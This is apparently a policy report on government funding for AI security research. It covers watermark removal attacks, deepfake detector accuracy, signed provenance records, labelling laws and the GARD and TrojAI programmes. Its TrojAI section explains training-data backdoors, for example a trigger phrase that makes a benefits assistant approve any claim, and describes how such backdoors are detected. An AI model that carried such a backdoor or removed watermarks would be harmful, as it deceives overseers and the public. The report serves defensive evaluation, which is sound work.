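Because the detector rarely flags text written without the key, only a tiny share of all good answers can appear marked. An attacker who moves at random among the good answers will eventually reach one almost unrelated to the starting point, and that answer will almost certainly be unmarked. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three watermarks for language models and on others for image generators, and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality.

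Both assumptions are realistic for a one-page letter, because a small model can rephrase a sentence and judge whether the result reads well. They are doubtful for a long legal analysis that the attacker doesn't understand, because changing one word could introduce an error the attacker wouldn't notice. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

Defenders of watermarking reply that a mark can be useful even if it can be removed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered only attackers whose only unwatermarked models are much weaker than the watermarked one, since an attacker with an equally good unwatermarked model would use that instead. Dathathri and colleagues accept that no detection method is foolproof and present SynthID-Text as a complement to other methods.

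How useful the detector's result is depends on how many people remove the watermark. Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 letters of 400 tokens each, after replacing a quarter of the words in 200 of them. At textGrain's rates in the editing test, the detector would catch about 770 of the letters. If the fraudsters had edited 800, it would catch about 320. A watermark is therefore much better for finding careless copying, or for keeping machine-written text out of training data, than for stopping criminals who know about it.

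Image watermarks have also done badly against determined opponents. At NeurIPS 2024, a large AI conference, researchers held a public contest to remove invisible watermarks while preserving image quality. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) explains that the organisers measured how many images a detector still recognised as watermarked when set to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and scored image quality separately. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that its team, which came fifth out of 65, removed the watermarks from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. That the fifth-placed team removed every watermark suggests that the leading teams were competing mainly on quality. StegaStamp is a published design from 2020, so the result doesn't show how well SynthID would resist the same teams.

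### Shared detectors, tests and keys

Companies risked losing users if they watermarked their output and their competitors did not. In 2024 OpenAI had a working text watermark but held it back, and Digital Trends reported that 30% of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would switch to another chatbot if the company used it. The EU's rules have reduced this risk by applying to all providers in its market, but they leave gaps that public funding could fill.

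OpenAI designed its checking tool to recognise only OpenAI's content, and Anthropic says that its key can't identify text from any other AI. Someone with a suspicious letter would therefore have to try each company's detector in turn. Puccetti proposes a shared detector, a central service that would look for a valid signature and otherwise pass the text to each participating company's detector. In a less demanding version, several trusted organisations would each run such a service. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies that follow the EU's code of practice must make their watermark detectors work together by February 2027, and a shared detector is one of four permitted ways to do so.

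A shared service that runs several companies' watermark detectors needs each one to be much stricter than it would be on its own. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, the service will wrongly flag about 18%. To keep the total at 1%, each detector's false positive rate would have to stay near 0.05%, and each would then miss more watermarked text. No single company has a reason to lower its own detection rate to make the combined result reliable, so whoever runs the service would have to set a common limit on false positives.

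Common tests would also help. Published results are hard to compare because Kirchenbauer and colleagues aimed for 3 false alarms in 100,000, the image contest for 1 in 1,000 and OpenAI for 1 in 100. OpenAI says that its system, textGrain, matched or outperformed the others it tested, including SynthID-Text, but OpenAI chose the tests. A public laboratory could test every system on the same lengths, languages, subjects and edits, at the same false alarm rate. It could also pay skilled people to attack each system, as AISI has done for prompt injection. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would make such tests easier.

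The hardest question is who should hold the watermark keys. In these schemes the same key adds and detects the watermark, so anyone who can run the detector independently can also forge the mark. Companies can avoid sharing the key by running the detector themselves and returning only an answer. But a fraudster could then submit a letter, change a few words and try again until it passed. Search Engine Journal cites the argument that public detection helps both people checking content and people trying to remove watermarks. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend watching for repeated queries with slightly different versions of a text.

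Companies currently differ on who can use their detectors. Google lets anyone check images and audio. Anthropic limits its text detector to organisations such as regulators, the police, news media, researchers and educational bodies, and to businesses with their own legal duty to check. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. A claimant with a suspicious letter can't use either text detector, although the office could perhaps apply on her behalf.

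If a public body held every company's watermarking keys, one theft would let criminals forge all the watermarks. If the companies keep the keys, they control the evidence about their own products and may see every private letter that people submit for checking. As a compromise, a government could fund independent organisations to run the detectors on secure computers that prevent the keys from being copied, and to delete each text after checking it. It would also need rules on replacing stolen keys and keeping old ones. A court in 2032 might need to test a letter from 2026, and if the company had closed and nobody had kept its key, the watermark would be useless as evidence.

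## Detection, signed records and labelling rules

A fraudster who writes letters with an open-weight model can leave out the watermark, and a photograph from an ordinary camera has none. Two other methods can help with such material: detectors, which look for traces that AI generators leave by accident, and signed records, which let the maker of a file prove where it came from.

### What a detector learns

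Image and video generators tend to leave faint patterns in the fine detail of a picture, and some produce motion that differs slightly from motion in real footage. Researchers train a neural network on thousands of real and generated examples to tell the two apart.

The network may learn the wrong difference between real and fake videos. If every real video in the collection runs at 30 frames per second and every fake at 24, it can score perfectly by checking the frame rate. It will then mistake a fake that runs at 30 for a real video, much as the agent in the coin experiment failed when researchers moved the coin.

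### Accuracy on unfamiliar material

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, either on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The collection held 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images.

AUC measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine items, with 0.5 equal to guessing. One video detector's AUC fell from 0.96 on its original test data to 0.63 on the new collection. An audio detector's fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and an image detector's from 0.98 to 0.53.

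Further training on part of the collection raised the best video detector's accuracy to 75% and the best audio detector's to 86%. The best commercial products reached 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The audio scores are probably too high, because when the team couldn't trace a clip's source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. For images, a commercial product may offer little advantage over an open one. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports 81% from a simple open design that had scored 63% in the original study.

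More recent tests show the same weakness. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them fake. They compressed each video between one and 20 times to imitate reposting on services such as WhatsApp and TikTok. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine videos, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes.

The table gives the AUC of three of these detectors on an earlier test set, on the new videos before any reposting, and on the same videos after five rounds of compression.

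| Detector | Evidence it uses | Earlier test set | New videos | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | Fine detail | 0.98 | 0.93 | About 0.5 |
| Skyra-RL | The content of the scene, which it also describes in words | 0.74 | 0.63 | About 0.57 |
| D3 | Changes between frames | About 0.69 | About 0.69 | About 0.69 |

WaveRep performed well on new generators but less well after compression, which discards the fine detail it relies on. Changing the generators and subjects reduced Skyra-RL's performance more than compression did. D3 performed consistently but poorly, and at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only about 1% of fakes, which is no better than chance.

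D3 also treated ordinary camera faults as signs of AI, so its false alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on genuine videos with problems such as autofocus that keeps readjusting or grain in low light. Two detectors that analyse the content of a scene missed more fakes when the video showed war, crime or disasters. Real footage of such events is often shaky and blurred, so a low-quality fake looks normal.

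Liu and colleagues simulated the reposting and chose difficult material, so a video straight from a generator may be easier to detect. But another test, built from real videos of crises, also found that sharing on social media weakens detection (*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026)).

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited still images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. All ten specialised visual detectors tested did worse on it than their averages on eight earlier test sets. The detector with the best earlier average fell from 95% to 61% in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine pictures passed. Guessing gives 50%.

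General-purpose AI models did better. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. Some of these models' success comes from having information about news events. Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Models have no comparable information about private places such as a claimant's kitchen.

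In one case in the collection, similar to those a benefits office handles, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. Most of the picture was still real, and Yu and colleagues found that most detectors missed some edits of this kind. Scanned documents are difficult too. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, detectors' performance on text-heavy images varies sharply with page layout and can get worse after JPEG compression.

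### Why a good detector still accuses innocent people

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 documents, of which 500 are AI-generated. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will therefore flag 450 AI-generated documents and 95 of the 9,500 that people wrote. Even with a 1% false positive rate, about one in six flagged documents was written by a person.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of documents that are machine-made to begin with. If only 50 of the 10,000 are machine-made, the same detector correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags about 100. More than two-thirds of its accusations are then false. In general, the share of flags that are correct is:

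bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, t is the share of machine-made items that the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. The next table applies the formula to 10,000 items, 500 of them machine-made, using the hypothetical detector and two measured ones.

| Detector | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False accusations | Share of flags that are false |
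|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 90% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, on images in circulation | 60% | 1.6% | 300 | 149 | 33% |
| WaveRep, on reposted video | 14% | 1% | 71 | 95 | 57% |

An office could use a second detector to confirm each flag, but detectors often fail on the same items. If the two made mistakes independently and each had the hypothetical detector's error rates, both would flag about 405 machine-made documents and only one human document. For 37% of the AI images in Yu and colleagues' collection, however, at least three-quarters of the detectors and models wrongly classified the image as real. Several detectors could also wrongly flag the same unusual but genuine document.

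As with a watermark, even a correct flag isn't a sign of fraud. The office could reasonably use a detector to decide which documents a caseworker should check first, but it shouldn't stop anyone's payment because of the score.

### DARPA's programmes and their successors

DARPA has funded this research since 2016, first through its Media Forensics programme and then, from 2020 to September 2024, through Semantic Forensics (SemaFor). DARPA's *Semantic Forensics* describes SemaFor's three aims as detection, attribution and characterisation. For a suspicious letter, that would mean finding out whether a machine wrote it, which person or group it came from, and whether its purpose was malicious.

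DARPA released nearly two dozen of the resulting tools under open or permissive licences, according to Notebookcheck. In March 2024 the agency also announced AI FORCE, a series of public challenges on recognising AI-generated images, speech and video. According to DARPA's *Challenge 3*, new tasks would appear every four weeks to help researchers keep up with new generators.

DARPA then passed AI FORCE to the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. Under the agreement, DSRI manages the challenges and awards research grants at academic conferences. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), which announced the transfer, says the two programmes lowered the risk of developing new detection tools, but gives no budget or measure of accuracy to support that claim.

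SemaFor's tests were open only to its participants, so outsiders have to look elsewhere for evidence. DSRI has sponsored two contests, both called SAFE, in which teams submitted detectors without seeing any of the test material, so they could not train on it.

*Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect synthetic speech. The winning detector had a balanced accuracy of 87% on unaltered recordings and 80% after ordinary processing such as MP3 compression. When the organisers disguised the fakes, for example by adding car noise or playing them through a loudspeaker and recording them again, its balanced accuracy fell to 66% and it caught only 39% of the fakes.

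The organisers set the difficulty by choosing material on which two SemaFor detectors both scored 83%, so that score is not an independent measure of SemaFor's success. Even so, the best of more than 700 submissions beat it by only four points on unaltered speech. The winning team scored 52% on its first attempt and improved with feedback from a public scoreboard. A benefits office that buys a detector does not get this feedback, because nobody tells it which letters were fake.

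The video contest used 13 generators and 21 sources of real footage. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports a best balanced accuracy of 86% on unaltered videos and 74% after changes such as resizing, added captions or compression. Filming a screen with another camera hurt detection the most. No detector worked well at false alarm rates below 1%, so a large platform using one would get many false alarms.

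One team trained its detector on fakes from a single generator, and it did well on most of the other 12. Teams also had success with passing a real picture through a generator's encoder and decoder, which produces a copy with the same content plus the generator's traces. The detector then can't succeed by learning the subject matter. Such methods seem to have made new generators less of a problem, but ordinary processing still destroys much of the evidence.

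NIST's 2024 report on synthetic content, AI 100-4, reviews watermarks and signed records as well as detectors. NIST also runs GenAI, a set of evaluations in which some teams build generators and others try to recognise their output. The generators can supply new fakes for each round, unlike a fixed collection such as Deepfake-Eval-2024.

Companies already sell detectors, so governments would do more good by funding shared tests, as with watermarks. These tests would have to stay hidden, add new fakes every few months and include the kinds of compression files go through in practice. Private funders have paid for much of the testing so far. Camp.org supported Deepfake-Eval-2024, and DSRI sponsored both SAFE contests.

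### How a signed record works

A signed record avoids the base-rate problem because the person checking it doesn't have to guess. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The standard uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make.

Suppose the benefits office sends a claimant a letter as a PDF file.

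1. **Signing.** The office's software calculates a hash of the file, which changes if anyone alters the content. It puts the hash into a record, called a manifest, along with details such as the date and whether AI helped to write the letter. It signs the manifest with the office's secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a trusted organisation confirms that the key belongs to the office.
2. **Editing.** If a translator changes the letter using software that supports the standard, the software adds a second manifest. This lists the changes, refers back to the first manifest and carries the translator's own signature.
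3. **Checking.** The claimant's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the latest manifest. It also checks the signature and looks up the certificate's issuer in a list of trusted issuers.

If a fraudster changes the account number, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. He can't repair the record without the office's key. Unlike a detector, this check won't get worse as generators improve, because it doesn't depend on how the content looks.

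The record proves who signed a file, but not that the content is true. A fraudster can sign a false letter in his own name, and a claimant who sees only a tick may not read whose name it is. Someone can also use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen, and the camera will produce a valid record for that photograph.

The more common problem is that the record disappears. A fraudster can delete it, but many platforms also discard it, without bad intentions, when they compress uploaded files. Keeping the old manifest isn't enough, because compression changes the content and the hash no longer matches. Like the translator's software, the platform would have to sign a new manifest that describes the compression. Alternatively, the maker can keep a copy of the record in an online database and put in the file a watermark that points to that copy, but this works only while the watermark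 survives.

A missing record is therefore weak evidence. If the office signs 10,000 letters and messaging services strip the record from 30% of them, claimants who treat every letter without a record as fake will throw away 3,000 real ones. The rule would work much better if the office delivered its letters through a channel it controlled. Photographs from the public are harder to verify, because most honest claimants own phones that attach no record.

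### What EU law now requires

Laws on marking and labelling give companies a reason to pay for some of this research. The most detailed is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, most of which has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to mark their output. As of 4 December, the marking duty covers both old and new systems, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains. Content made before 2 August doesn't need a label.

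Article 50 requires providers, which supply AI systems, to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Deployers, which use the systems, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This disclosure rule would probably not cover a benefits office's letter to one claimant, but the company that supplied the office's model would still have to mark the text.

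Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Independent experts prepared it, and the European Commission announced the final version in June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since accepted it as adequate. Companies that sign the code can rely on its measures, while others have to show that their own methods meet the law. The first draft, from December 2025, called for several layers, such as a watermark together with attached information, because no single technique was considered enough (Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Draft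 Code Of Practice On AI Labelling And Transparency*).

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable where this is technically feasible (Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live*). No known watermark is reliable in a short text or survives heavy paraphrasing, so the requirement would be impossible to meet without that qualification. But the qualification makes the duty depend on the state of research, and companies have an interest in claiming that little is feasible. Regulators would need independent tests to judge such claims.

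An honest deployer knows how a video was made and can disclose a deepfake without any new technology. Enforcing the rule against a dishonest deployer is much harder. If a video carries no mark, a regulator has to prove that AI made it, and the best detector in Liu and colleagues' test would miss about 86% of fakes at a 1% false alarm rate. The regulator would usually need other evidence, such as the original footage or the publisher's files.

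### Rules in China and California

Several other governments, including those of China, South Korea, India and some US states, are developing or enforcing rules on AI-generated material, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2*. China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels on AI content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata.

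Companies can easily add both kinds of label, but users can remove them. The Chinese measures therefore have platforms help check uploads. A platform that finds no label but detects other traces of AI may mark the item as suspected AI content. This depends on detectors and is subject to the base-rate problem. If people upload ten million items a day and 5% are machine-made, a 1% false alarm rate would mark 95,000 genuine items as suspected AI content every day.

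California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio from large providers but leaves out text, where watermarks are weakest. It requires a hidden disclosure that is permanent or extremely difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. Published removal contests suggest that image watermarks fall well short of that standard against skilled attackers. Providers must also offer a free tool that recognises their own content, which they can do because each company knows its own mark.

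From January 2027, a 2025 amendment to the Californian law prohibits large platforms from knowingly removing provenance information that follows a widely adopted standard, where keeping it is technically feasible. Platforms can largely meet this requirement with existing methods, since they can sign a new manifest whenever they compress a file.

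## What completed programmes have delivered

Much of the research that these laws depend on is still under way, so the best evidence of what public money achieves comes from programmes that have ended. GARD and TrojAI, which the US government started in 2019, produced papers and tools that other researchers can use, but neither provides evidence that AI systems now fail less often.

### Four levels of success

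A funded project can lead to papers, tools that other people can use, adoption by AI developers and, finally, fewer failures in use. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, developers might adopt a new defence against prompt injection, but a benefits office using their systems would be no safer if attackers switched to a method the defence didn't stop.

Evidence that a programme has reduced failures is by far the hardest to collect. Suppose 1% of offices suffer a serious leak each year and a new defence halves that rate. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 offices with the defence and 4,700 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A programme without such evidence may still have worked, but its funder should not present a count of papers as proof that it improved security.

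The table shows what three US programmes and the first round of the UK's Alignment Project can document.

| Programme | Papers | Reusable tools | Adoption by developers | Fewer failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Yes, including part of the 2023 work on text watermarks | Yes | Handed to a Pentagon office; actual use not documented | Not documented |
| TrojAI | Yes, 127 listed | Yes | Used by other researchers; no commercial product documented | Not documented |
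| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Not documented in the government's 2024 summary | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Alignment Project, first round | None listed on the fund's page | None listed | Too early | Too early |

### GARD and manipulated inputs

DARPA created GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) to protect AI systems from inputs that attackers have altered to fool them. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car's software that misread an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Attackers can use a sticker, or noise too faint for a person to notice. Most defences at the time stopped only particular attacks, and DARPA wanted ones that worked against broad categories of them. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams in a four-year project, whose value Intel (2020) gave only as "multimillion-dollar".

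DARPA's *GARD* lists four public outputs:

- Armory, a platform for testing defences in repeatable scenarios;
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library for attacking and defending models;
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool systems that detect objects;
- a collection from Google Research of "test dummies" that represent common approaches to defence.

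GARD paid to improve ART, a library that other researchers had already developed, according to DARPA (2021). A count of ART's users would therefore overstate what GARD achieved. To measure GARD's contribution, an evaluator would have to know how many people would have used the library without the improvements.

Armory lets researchers test a defence against known attacks and check whether the defence still works when the scenario changes. This is better than relying on a single test, but a defence can withstand every known attack and still fail when an attacker adapts to it. Nasr and colleagues later found this with defences against prompt injection.

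GARD also helped pay for the text watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, which had little to do with the programme's original aims, such as preventing AI systems from misreading stop signs. An evaluation limited to those aims would omit the watermark.

GARD wound down in fiscal year 2024. The Pentagon requested $10 million for that final year and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for the armed forces, and released open-source tools to the public. It ended its deepfake programme, SemaFor, in a similar way. These handovers don't show that anyone installed the tools.

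GARD's defences may also have had few real attacks to stop. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the system. DARPA was making the case for SABER, a new programme on the security of AI in battlefield conditions, so even after GARD it still saw a need to find out how much these attacks mattered outside the laboratory.

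### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

A backdoor, or Trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone who tampered with the benefits assistant's training data could make it approve any claim that included a certain odd phrase. Staff who tested it on ordinary claims would notice nothing wrong. Unlike prompt injection, this attack requires access to the training data or the model before the office starts using the assistant.

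The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up TrojAI to detect backdoors in finished models. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) outlined a two-year effort, starting with models that classify small images. Work started in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to include ways of removing backdoors and more kinds of AI. The last test rounds took place in 2024, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, reported the results in January 2026.

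For each round, NIST prepared clean and backdoored models and released some for practice. Research teams submitted detectors, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen, without internet access or human help. Anyone could enter, and a public leaderboard showed the scores.

A detector had to state the probability *p* that a model contained a backdoor. Its penalty was −log *p* if there was a backdoor and −log(1 − *p*) if there wasn't, so a confident mistake brought a large penalty. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.69. A detector that answers 99% for every backdoored model and 90% for every clean one separates the two groups perfectly, but with equal numbers of each its average penalty is 1.16, worse than answering 50% every time. The organisers therefore began to report AUC as well, which measures only how well a detector ranks the models. Even with a perfect AUC, a buyer would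 still have to decide what score was high enough to reject a model.

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best when the model is small and the detector has similar models to learn from. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably sets off a wrong response. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

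Good scores in the official rounds could be misleading. In a 2024 round on language models, the leading detectors from four teams each had a perfect AUC of 1, but every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was roughly equal to guessing. That sample is small, and in an earlier question-answering round the same kind of change typically lowered AUC by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker may not need a reliable backdoor, because one that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

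IARPA wanted TrojAI to produce software that was easy to add to a system and could detect backdoors quickly, accurately and robustly before deployment. The programme fell short of this for large language models. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to retune them for each round. Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem and describe large language models as a security crisis. The gaps they list in their work include models with more than seven billion weights, reasoning models and AI agents, which together make up most of what an office would buy today.

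These negative results are useful because they give buyers good reason not to rely on a scan alone. TrojAI also found that clean models can develop "natural" backdoors by learning a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, so some of its detection methods can help find ordinary faults. In another experiment, combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from a single team, although the advantage varied on a further set of hidden models. This is modest evidence for funding several approaches at once.

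### What happened after TrojAI

TrojAI's final report lists 127 papers. Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, put the number at more than 150 in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. Neither figure measures the papers' quality or how many would have appeared without IARPA's funding.

Evidence that outsiders use the data is more informative. Reese said that the Alan Turing Institute, which wasn't part of the programme, had used TrojAI's data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models trained by reinforcement learning. He also said the data had become something of a standard in research on such attacks. But Reese was describing a programme he managed, and according to the final report, outside researchers were less involved than hoped.

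Adoption by developers was still only a hope. Reese wanted to see commercial "antivirus" software for AI models and an independent organisation that would certify models before governments bought them. He said some of the research teams might start companies, but he couldn't promise it.

Knowledge from completed programmes may carry over into others. GovSignals lists IARPA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which received GARD's tools, among the government sponsors of AI Forge.

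### Programmes with little to show yet

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, a partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, funds basic research on AI systems that are safe "with high levels of confidence". Researchers who claim that a system meets a safety specification must support the claim with rigorous analysis, confirmed by experiments, mathematical proof or both. The National Science and Technology Council described these aims in July 2024 but did not report the programme's awards, spending or results.

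That isn't evidence of failure, because university researchers usually publish their results in separate papers, and nobody has to combine them into a final report like TrojAI's. An evaluator would have to search papers' acknowledgements for the programme's grant numbers, then find out whether anyone used the results. NSF could make this much easier by publishing one page that links each award to its papers and software, and updating it for several years after the funding ends.

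The Alignment Project and the newer AI Forge are too recent to judge. The AI Security Institute lists no findings on the Alignment Project's page, and even that fund's one-year projects may not have finished.

DARPA (2026) has at least given AI Forge an aim that outsiders could check. The programme is meant to make difficult research less risky so that leading AI companies will invest in it. DARPA could later check whether companies put their own money into the funded topics. It should also compare these with the topics it considered but did not fund, because companies might have invested in the funded ones anyway.

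### Research that falls behind the models

Public programmes take years, but developers may replace a model within months. A defence built around one model's weaknesses may therefore be useless by the time researchers publish it.

GARD and TrojAI both began when image recognition was the obvious target. TrojAI's original two years would have ended in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Because IARPA extended the programme, it could run a round on large language models in April 2024, 14 months after Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models. TrojAI's extension is a reason to favour long programmes that can change their targets. AI Forge can change its challenges every six months, but each team has only a year, so the funder can change direction more easily than the researchers can.

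Equipment can also limit a programme to older models. Each of TrojAI's test servers had a single chip, at first with 32 gigabytes of memory. The organisers later replaced the machine's six chips with four 40-gigabyte ones. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, so testing one would have required all four of the newer chips.

Some results stay useful longer than others. A detector tuned to small image classifiers is of little use to someone buying a language model in 2026. The lesson that testers should keep their models hidden from the research teams still applies, as does the finding that a detector can score perfectly and then fail on weaker backdoors. Mathematical results can last even longer. A funder that expects models to change quickly should ask which results will still be useful after the models in the proposal are replaced.

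### Staff and institutions

Few people combine the skills this research needs. TrojAI's call for proposals mentioned deep learning, cybersecurity, data mining and methods for explaining a model's decisions. Teams also needed software engineers to package experimental code so that it would run on NIST's computers without their help. A project that loses the only person who understands its code may fail even if it gets more money.

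Safety researchers can often earn more at an AI company or a non-profit such as Resolution. Even if they do similar work there, the public project they leave can lose months, which is a large share of a one-year project. AI Forge lets project leaders commit as little as 20% of their working time, so a team may depend heavily on junior staff who are looking for their next job.

Good records reduce the damage from staff turnover. IARPA planned for TrojAI's teams to meet weekly, release code regularly and discuss their research in shared channels, whose contents it would publish when the programme ended. Jeff Alstott managed the programme in 2019, and Reese was managing it by the end.

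Public institutes face a similar risk when their name and mission change, as happened at the US testing centre CAISI. A new administration may drop a line of research before anyone has checked whether it worked, or stop maintaining a dataset that others rely on. But technical work can continue through a change of administration, as it did when NIST ran TrojAI's tests from 2020 to 2024.

### How a funder could measure its own effect

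Funders usually describe what their grant recipients achieved, but good researchers might have found money elsewhere, so this doesn't show what difference the grants made. AISI asks Challenge Fund applicants to propose work that wouldn't happen otherwise, but it could also check what happened to those it rejected.

One method is to compare applicants just above and just below the funding line, because their proposals were almost equally good. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. A simple version fits this equation to the results:

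outcome = a + b(score − cut-off) + τ × funded + error

Here "funded" is 1 for applicants who got a grant and 0 for the others. The constant *a* is the expected outcome at the cut-off without a grant, *b* is how much outcomes improve with each extra point from the reviewers, and τ (tau) is the effect of the grant.

Suppose the cut-off for a grant is a score of 70 out of 100, and 30% of applicants who scored 69 later released a tool that other people used, compared with 45% of those who scored 71. If that share normally rises by 2 percentage points for each point of the score, better proposals account for 4 percentage points of the 15-point difference and the grant accounts for the other 11.

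The method fails if officials raise a favoured proposal's score to lift it above the funding cutoff. It also measures the effect of funding only on proposals near the cutoff, and the best proposals may benefit more or less than those do. TrojAI couldn't have used it, because IARPA chose teams partly for how well their work fitted together and so had no single ranking. Its public leaderboard offered a rough alternative, since outsiders could enter detectors that IARPA hadn't paid for. However, the outsiders who chose to enter may have differed from the funded teams in many ways besides funding.

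Drawing lots gives a fairer comparison between funded and unfunded proposals. The funder pays for the clearly excellent proposals, rejects the clearly weak ones and picks at random from those in between. Apart from the money, the winners and losers of the draw differ only by chance. The public loses little by this if reviewers can't reliably tell the middle proposals apart.

The main difficulty is sample size. Suppose a funder draws 20 winners from 40 proposals, and a grant raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%. The margin of error would be about 30 percentage points, so the funder couldn't distinguish even this large effect from luck. It would need about 90 funded and 90 unfunded proposals for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The whole Alignment Project funded only about 60, and AI Forge's $40 million would pay for 26 grants of the maximum size allowed in its first cycle. Funders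 would have to combine several rounds or agree on a common measure of success.

Counting papers would show funders whether grants lead to publications, but not whether the research is useful. To evaluate defences against prompt injection, funders could pay independent testers to attack the work of funded and unfunded teams, without telling the testers which teams had received grants. They could also check after three years whether any developer had adopted each defence.

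No AI safety funder appears to have published either kind of comparison. AISI could start by following up the proposals that narrowly missed out in the Alignment Project's first round, if it kept the reviewers' scores. It could also include a lottery in its next grant programme.
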